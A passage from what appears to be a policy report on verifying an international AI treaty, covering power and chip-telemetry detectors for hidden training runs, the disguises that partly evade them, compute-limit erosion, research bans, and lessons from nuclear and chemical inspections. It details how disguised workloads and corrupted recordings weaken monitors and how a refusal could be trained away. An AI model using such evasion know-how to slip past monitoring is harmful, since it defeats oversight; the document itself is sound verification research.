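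The strongest disguise, a variant the researchers added later, hid training in 73 percent of windows. The combined test still caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours, and at least 87 percent over a whole day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. Months of monitoring would still miss nearly all the runs that escaped, because the evidence against them was not building up.

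Disguise also makes training less efficient. In small experiments with a language model of 30 million parameters, the most effective disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, and the second most effective required 267 percent more. A developer trying to evade detection would therefore have good reason to choose the first. If a frontier model needed the same 93 percent increase, a two-year run that would otherwise use 20,000 H100s would need about 38,600. That might be too many for a private group, but a government with several large declared sites could probably supply them.

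These results all come from simulated power recordings. The model of training rests on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The detector also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, whereas the real training jobs in Parshall's recordings repeated every 10 to 16 seconds. Inspectors could widen the search, but each measurement would then take longer.

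Some innocent activity produces a similar beat in power use, including certain scientific programs, large batches of inference and a chip's own power controls. These would set off false alarms day after day, and combining more time windows would make the false alarms look more convincing. Inspectors would therefore need a list of known causes at each site. Data centres may also install equipment that smooths out the beat to help the grid, so inspectors might need a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

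A bigger problem for a treaty is that some training would be legal. The detector can show that a site is probably training something, but not how many FLOP the run has used. If the site has permission for small runs, inspectors would still have to examine the logs.

### Measurements on single chips

Inspectors get a clearer signal when they can measure closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tested four disguises that were new to the program. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected between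 48 and 88 percent, or at least 98 percent once they added a rule for that case. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

A probe this fast raises the secrecy problem again. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's structure, its weights and users' text. A company might reasonably accept a slow meter on its main supply but refuse a fast probe on every chip.

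Chips also report their power use, temperature and memory activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to recognise training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip. The method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training, and its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. It needs no new equipment, but the readings pass through software that the chip's operator controls. It therefore suits a cloud company checking its customers, who can't alter the readings. It won't be trustworthy for checking a company or government that owns the chips until chips can protect their readings from tampering.

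These programs learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip's declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

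The method depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out one kind of declared work, the monitor raised an alarm almost all the time, which inspectors would at least notice. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous because they can cause the monitor to miss training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. The experiment also used a single small model, whereas a commercial site may run many models and would have to record them all.

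The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is good for one chip, but at that rate 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so monitoring every chip would require a combined test like the one for whole sites. The rate at a busy site is uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the test.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or changed its software for a good reason. Inspectors could ask for the logs from the minutes that triggered the alarm and re-run that work in the trusted cluster, which would take far less computation than re-running everything.

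## Secret research and the people who do it

Even if inspectors knew what every chip in the world was doing, AI could still become more dangerous, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the law sets the limit at 10²⁵. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the computing needed for that model falls tenfold in

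ln 10 / ln *g* years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If efficiency triples every year, this takes about 2.1 years, after which anyone could train the dangerous model legally. If efficiency grows by 50 percent a year, it takes about 5.7 years.

Nobody knows the real rate well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the latest figure, which combines four earlier estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight is on the cost of running finished models, which makes the figure an imperfect guide to training. For training, Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year and thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible.

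The lowest and highest rates in the table measure narrower things than the others. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls, and its result depends on subjective weights.

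| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time for the computing needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli, combined | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho, best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 7 months |

A negotiator choosing a limit might reasonably plan for Ho's figure while hoping that Tadepalli's is right. But a ban might itself slow efficiency gains. Ho argues that much of the measured gain comes from better data and from a few design changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. Gundlach and other researchers retrained old and new designs at several sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Their results imply gains of about 1.6 times a year for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.2 times for runs of 10²³. If developers gain efficiency partly by building bigger models, a law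 that stops them from building those models would also remove some of the gain.

This is reassuring about people training models on a few home computers, but less so about a project just below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is large enough to benefit from most of these improvements.

### Research on sixteen chips

Many new ideas can be tested without a large data centre, which limits how much chip controls would slow this research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing was used to develop 36 innovations that went into two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. Using the same data, one of Barnett's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that about two-thirds took less computing capacity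 than 16 H100s, the amount the draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring.

The most important innovation on the list, the Transformer, was also among those that needed the least compute. This 2017 design, which underlies nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. At the rate Parshall assumes, 16 H100s could repeat all the published experiments in under an hour.

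Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests of whether an idea works in a large model. Both can take far more computing. The computing used for each innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so future ones may need more than 16 chips. However, people working under a ban would have more reason to economise on computing than these researchers, who had little.

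The NanoGPT contest suggests that a small group can do a lot. Its entrants use eight H100s, half the treaty's limit, and METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Some of the contest's tricks probably won't work in larger models, but a secret group could afford to try many of them.

### What a research ban would forbid

The treaty's drafters want to restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes *controlled* research, which inspectors would monitor, from *banned* research, which nobody would be allowed to do. The ban would mainly cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable. It might also cover the design of better AI chips and methods that would help people evade inspection, such as better distributed training.

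Scher leaves open exactly where the boundary should be, and the drafters concede that they don't yet have a workable definition, which would be hard to write. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as safety research, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. Other innovations on Barnett's list perform mathematically identical calculations faster, so an inspector would have to decide whether speeding up a calculation counts as AI research.

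The draft treaty avoids part of this problem with a list of approved techniques. According to Scher and colleagues, any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on the list, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. The inspectors would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not judge whether an unfamiliar one was dangerous. A secret group could still develop new methods on hidden chips, but it couldn't use them in a declared data centre without giving itself away.

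Even a ban that some people broke could slow progress a lot. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. When efficiency triples annually, the computing needed falls tenfold in 2.1 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same drop would take 21 years with a tenth of the effort and 210 years with a hundredth. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would reduce progress by less than nine-tenths.

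### How many people matter?

The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. These figures are guesses, and the number of critical people is the least reliable because nobody has tested it.

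One member of the institute guesses that if the 500 best researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. If efficiency now triples every year, it would then grow by about 44 percent a year, and a tenfold gain would take 6.3 years instead of 2.1. Police and intelligence agencies could plausibly track 500 people.

But the list would need constant revision. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If the other companies hired at that rate, 5,000 technical staff would become more than 11,000 in a year. A ban would also end many of these people's usual work, and some might accept an illegal offer. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. An AI ban might need a similar programme,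 which would have to compete with the salaries AI companies pay.

### Insiders, spies and auditors

Anyone who knows about a secret project might reveal it. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. A project with 20 insiders would then have a 96 percent chance of staying secret for two years (0.999⁴⁰). With 200 insiders the chance would be 67 percent, and with 2,000 it would be 2 percent. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but governments can try to raise the actual chance that an insider reveals a project.

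Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a foreign government's project may not lead to a fine, so the reward would have to come from public funds. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Without it, a researcher who reports a project in an authoritarian country would also be risking their family's safety.

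Insiders also have to know that the work is forbidden. People in a government laboratory may assume that their superiors have permission. Scher proposes that national leaders state publicly that taking part is a serious offence even under orders, although a leader running a secret project could say the same.

Hiring may expose a secret project before anyone leaks it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers unnoticed, because there are so few of them. Investigators could look for well-known researchers who leave their jobs and stop publishing. Police could also pose as recruiters for an illegal project, as they already pose as drug buyers. This would catch some willing researchers and make the rest wonder whether any offer was genuine. Such stings wouldn't work in a country whose police were protecting the project.

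Regular interviews with known researchers could help, but lie detectors would add little. The CIA and the National Security Agency use polygraphs on all their staff, even though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested all 70,000 conference attendees, 50 of whom were hiding illegal work, with a test that caught 90 percent of liars and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people. The test would flag 45 guilty people and about 3,500 innocent ones.

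Scher suggests full-time auditors for companies that inspectors already know about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could read plans, talk to staff and ask about a team whose work nobody would explain. Software could check all the company's code for forbidden research, but inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all of it. Neither method would find a project at an organisation that nobody had thought to inspect.

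### What the Manhattan Project kept secret, and from whom

The American programme to build the atomic bomb employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The FBI checked their backgrounds, and the scientists at Los Alamos lived in a closed town where the authorities monitored their communications. The public did not learn the programme's purpose until August 1945, when the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

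If each of these people had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the project in a year, there would have been about 129 leaks a year. One reason so little came out is that most of the workers didn't know what they were making. A large project can therefore have few people who know its purpose. It also helped that the United States was at war and newspapers cooperated with the censors.

Soviet intelligence still learned about the bomb from the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who separately passed on details from inside Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Soviet scientists had also noticed a clue without any spying, which was that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. The physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin about this in 1942.

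The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a government can hide a huge project from its own public for years, but poor evidence that it can hide one from a determined rival. The Soviet Union used what its spies learned to copy the bomb, not to stop the project. A government that got a spy into a secret AI project might likewise prefer to steal the model weights and say nothing, which would leave the world with two covert projects.

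The United States was also much worse at watching the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, and the Americans discovered it from radioactive debris in the air. Training an AI model produces nothing comparable, so spies and whistleblowers would matter more.

A secret AI project could also be far smaller. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran its enormous plants, whereas an AI project could use chips that somebody else had made. A sudden silence would be harder to notice too, since the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. But recruitment might be more difficult. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead, although under a ban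 the start-up might also be illegal.

### When AI does the research

If AI could design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a covert project might need only chips, the weights of a capable model and a few people to supervise. In the earlier example, replacing 180 of 200 insiders with AI would raise the chance of keeping the secret for two years from 67 to 96 percent. Investigators would also have fewer suspicious hires to notice. Barnett expects rules aimed at human researchers to become far less effective then.

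The evidence is mixed on how close this is. One measure is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that AI can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. Tadepalli cites METR figures showing that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work because they have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope.

Early results on improving AI training itself are weaker. In preliminary runs, METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT contest. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR scored the agents' work at between zero and $3,000. Even the top of that range is only slightly more than METR's estimate of the human labour cost of one further 1 percent improvement.

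The AI companies' own evidence is hard to compare. Tadepalli notes that they report speed-ups from using AI in their research, but that each publishes different statistics. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only overall shares. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code classed as very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This suggests AI is helping programmers produce more code, but it doesn't show that AI is leading to better research ideas.

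A covert project today could probably replace many of its programmers with AI, but not the people who decide what is worth trying and notice when a result is wrong. It would therefore have fewer insiders than a similar project two years ago, though those who remained would be unusually well-known experts. Scher expects the balance between people and AI to shift substantially over the next several years.

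Tadepalli's model helps show what might happen then, because it assumes a fixed number of chips and human researchers, much as a hidden project would have. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks fast enough and the computing needed to run it falls fast enough. Both happened in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments and training. A hidden project would be short of that computing, so a runaway acceleration should be less likely there than at a large company.

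Reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal objections than reading everything a person writes, which would help inspectors when AIs do the research. Software could check the work on declared chips for forbidden research. But a finished model needs relatively few chips to run, so Scher thinks this would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored almost all chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse to help violate agreements. That might stop an ordinary customer, but a group that held the model's weights could train the refusal away.

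Restricting research would be easier before such models exist. For example, Scher suggests that a treaty could limit code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. These rules would also make new models much less useful to ordinary programmers.

### The cost to scientific freedom

Unlike chip controls, which restrict what people can own, a research ban restricts what they can investigate and publish. Scher lists measures including advance approval of research plans, review of papers before publication, monitoring software on work computers and, in the strictest version, secure offices where researchers can't bring their phones. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work the ban wasn't meant to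 restrict.

The closest American precedent for keeping AI research secret is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because far more people do it and the same methods have many civilian uses. A ban on publishing algorithms might also fail in court. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech protected by the US Constitution.

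Much of the burden would fall on people whose work poses little danger. If inspectors monitored all 70,000 conference attendees to control the 500 most important researchers, more than 99 percent of the people they monitored would be outside that group. Everyone else would lose too, because the algorithms that make dangerous models cheaper to train also make useful ones cheaper. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and thinks some delay is probably worth it.

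That position is reasonable if the danger is as great as Barnett believes and the ban covers only the research that creates it. But officials can't keep a ban that narrow until someone works out how to define that research, and in the meantime they would have a strong incentive to forbid too much.

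## What arms control inspections caught and missed

Nobody has yet inspected a country for forbidden AI training, so the closest record is from weapons inspections, and the nuclear record is the longest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that governments don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Parshall's search for a distributed training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would also need roughly 3,000 visits a year in the United States alone, even if inspectors knew the size of the hidden sites.

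### Counting plutonium

At a plant that handles plutonium, inspectors check the books much as an auditor would:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures only 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

That doesn't mean anyone stole it. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, explains that inputs and outputs inevitably differ at plants that process large amounts of plutonium. Powder sticks to equipment, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. But 40 kg is five times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, which is 8 kg, or roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

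The larger the plant, the harder it is to notice 8 kg. A 1 percent measurement error on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors want a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of years, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the error, or about 132 kg. To have a 95 percent chance of setting it off, a thief would have to take twice that:

3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a similar calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990. Miller got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, for a Japanese plant at Rokkasho with a slightly lower throughput. In the 8,000 kg example, a thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nobody had taken anything.

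Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does. This would help with large thefts but not with small ones. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg, inspectors would have to set the alarm threshold so low that the alarm would go off in 94 percent of years when nothing was stolen. Better measurements and more frequent stocktaking would help more. Monthly stocktaking would cut the 263 kg to about 22 kg, but the operator would have to keep interrupting production to measure what was in the plant.

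Discrepancies can also take years to explain. A fuel plant opened in Tokai, Japan, in 1988, and by 1994 about 69 kg of its plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments were too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out a theft. The agency wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. Reducing the unexplained amount to below 10 kg took until November 1996 and cost $100 million.

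At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accountants spotted a problem before the safety staff did, so the system worked in a sense. But nobody noticed for eight months, even though the company had told an IAEA conference four years earlier that its near-real-time accounting was fully operational.

### Are chips easier to count?

A 1 percent error in counting the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be about 200,000 chips, ten times the number needed for a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

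Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, though. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes bulk material, such as liquids and powders, from material in "item form", such as fuel assemblies, which can be identified individually. Inspectors can count items, read their serial numbers and seal their containers. Chips are items, so measurement errors need not build up, and a 1 percent discrepancy would come from bad records, unreported sales or fraud.

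Fraud is possible with items too. The glossary lists several tricks that would work just as well with chips:

- An operator can put dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did this with replica servers.
- A country can borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection. Serial numbers make this harder, but only if inspectors already know which chips belong where.
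- An operator can exaggerate how much it has thrown away. A company could likewise report working chips as broken.

Inspectors also have to detect missing material before it can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, while low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months because it needs more enrichment. According to Lyman, the agency therefore aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium.

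Missing chips resemble low-enriched uranium, since they do no harm until someone has used them for months. Inspectors would still need to detect the loss in less than a year, because a covert training run could finish in four and a half months. Stolen model weights are closer to a finished bomb, so an inspector who learns of the theft a week later is probably too late.

### Six secret nuclear projects

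Accounting can reveal that material is missing from a declared plant, but not that an undeclared plant exists. The table lists six projects that governments hid, with approximate start dates.

| Project | Start | Discovery | What revealed it | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector | Perhaps one to three years from a bomb |
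| North Korea | Mid-1980s | 1992 | Inspectors' samples, then American satellite images | Possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group; Western intelligence probably already knew | Enrichment plant still under construction |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | Enrichment plant still under construction |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | Reactor nearly finished, but no known plant to extract plutonium |
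| Libya | Mid-1990s | 2003 | Intelligence about its suppliers, then its own admission | Years away, with most centrifuges unassembled |

Only one of these discoveries began with routine inspections. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium just once, about 90 grams. Radioactive decay products in the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times over about three years. Inspectors are best at this kind of work, testing a specific claim against physical evidence.

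Iraq was the inspectors' worst failure. They visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year during the 1980s and found its declared material in order. Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at the site, but the inspectors had no right to enter them. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given them far greater powers.

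Al-Kibar shows the limits of satellite imagery. Syria enclosed the reactor in a plain, box-like building. American analysts had noticed the building but could not tell what it was for, and photographs taken inside settled the question. A data centre in a warehouse would present the same problem, and even a photograph of the inside would show only racks of servers, which are legal in most places.

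Four of the six projects were discovered before the plant or reactor had made any material for a bomb, which is a good record. But each had been running for between two and nine years. Discovery still came in time because building a bomb is slow. A covert AI project could finish a training run in less than the two years that the quickest of these discoveries took. Its operators would first have to gather chips and prepare a site, which would give investigators more time, but a government could do both before it signed an agreement.

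### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA began reforms so that it could check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. The main result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that countries can choose to accept.

Under the older agreements, a country mainly reports its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Under the protocol, it also reports uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and swab surfaces for tiny particles. They can also visit certain other places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. With these powers, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

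The protocol also encourages governments to admit secret nuclear work. South Korea ratified it in 2004 and, while preparing its first declaration, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. An AI agreement could copy this by asking governments for records of orders for chipmaking equipment, large cooling systems and power connections, as well as lists of chips. The records would all have to match, so a false declaration would take more work.

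Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that, even with the protocol, the agency could not ensure the discovery of all undeclared activities. According to figures from the early 2020s on Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, the agency had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries and was still evaluating another 60 that had accepted the protocol. In 45 countries without the protocol, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material they had declared. Many of these countries have little or no nuclear industry, but Syria has never brought the protocol into force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

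### The projects nobody found

The table contains only projects that somebody found. If each secret project had a 90 percent chance of discovery, six discoveries would suggest that fewer than one escaped. If the chance was 50 percent, they would suggest that another six escaped. We can't tell from the table which rate is right, because either could have produced the same six rows.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and told the world only in 1993. If it had kept quiet, historians might still be arguing about whether the bombs had existed. Other governments strongly suspected that it had a weapons programme, but inspectors had no right to visit its enrichment plant until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

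Nuclear projects may rarely stay hidden forever, because a government that wants to deter its enemies eventually has to let them know about its bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and most of them have tested one. The owner of a secret AI project might never reveal it in this way. They could use the model for research, hacking or military planning and let everyone assume that people had done the work.

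States also respond to how good they think detection is. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hiding a programme, "sprinting" for a bomb in the open, and "hedging", or building up skills and plants legally while putting off the decision. When detection is strong, hedging looks safer than hiding. A country could hedge under an AI agreement by building large declared data centres to run existing models, then expelling the inspectors and training new ones. Inspectors would notice this at once, but their warning would be useful only if the response was quick.

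### What inspectors can see in Iran

Inspectors can quickly lose track of material they had been monitoring, as happened in Iran. In June 2025 Iran had 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one significant quantity, so Iran had about ten. Then Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The IAEA has not been able to verify the stock since, and Iran has not disclosed what happened to it.

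The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of Iran's undamaged facilities by November 2025. But they carried out no inspections in the period before the agency's September 2026 meeting, according to the European Union's statement. In the following quarter they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

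Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that the agency still doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is, or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets.

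Iran argues that the United States would see whatever inspectors learned and might use it to plan further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling, and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran's stated reason is hard to dismiss when the United States has been at war with it for nine months, even though Iran has other reasons to keep inspectors out. A register of AI data centres could also serve as a list of targets, and a government that expected an attack would be reluctant to keep the register accurate.

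When nuclear inspectors return after a gap, they can still weigh and analyse whatever uranium they find. AI inspectors returning after a similar gap could recount a site's chips, but they could not learn what the chips had computed unless the operator had kept trustworthy logs. At Parshall's rate, 20,000 H100s left unwatched for 18 months could complete a run of 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Weapons made in ordinary buildings

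Enriching uranium takes a specialised plant, but germ weapons and nerve agents can be made in buildings that look like breweries, vaccine factories or pesticide works. Inspections for these weapons may therefore be a better guide to AI than nuclear inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme. From about 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials didn't believe this, but they couldn't send anyone to check.

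The West learned the scale of the programme only after some 15 years, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992 and estimated that it had employed about 30,000 people.

This is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret project. Many employees must have known only their own small task, as in the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union punished disloyalty severely. An authoritarian government with a few hundred AI researchers could reasonably hope to keep a training run secret for the two years it might take.

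In the 1990s governments tried to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made these disputes worse, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and an inspector who checks which one it is making may also learn a drug company's most valuable process.

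Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have confirmed the destruction of all the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that member states declared, a major success for arms control. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors oversaw their removal and destruction. But they also found traces of undeclared agents, and the government kept amending its declaration when they asked about gaps. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the inspectorate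 estimated there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in the country, far more than Syria had ever declared.

The inspections in Syria probably saved lives, since they led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. As in Iraq, the inspectors were much better at verifying what had been declared than at finding what hadn't. Removing most of a stockpile is a real achievement for a ban on chemical weapons, but it would be a smaller one for a ban on superintelligence if what remained was enough to build it.

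### Letting inspectors in without showing them everything

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol both allow *managed access*, which lets the host hide things the inspectors don't need to see. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain banned chemicals. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is obeying the treaty.

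Some of these methods would suit data centres well. Inspectors could pick racks at random and count the chips in them while covers hid everything else. The chemical test's yes-or-no result resembles the short answers that Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster would output. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, because inspectors need to know what the computers are running.

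Daley argues that even narrow answers can reveal a lot over time. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing. The host must also worry about what better AI will be able to infer from data that inspectors collect now. Daley therefore wants the host to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

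### The tests that the 1963 treaty left out

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations.

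In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many on-site inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. The treaty they signed that summer banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both sides could detect from a distance. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two countries went on to carry out well over a thousand tests underground.

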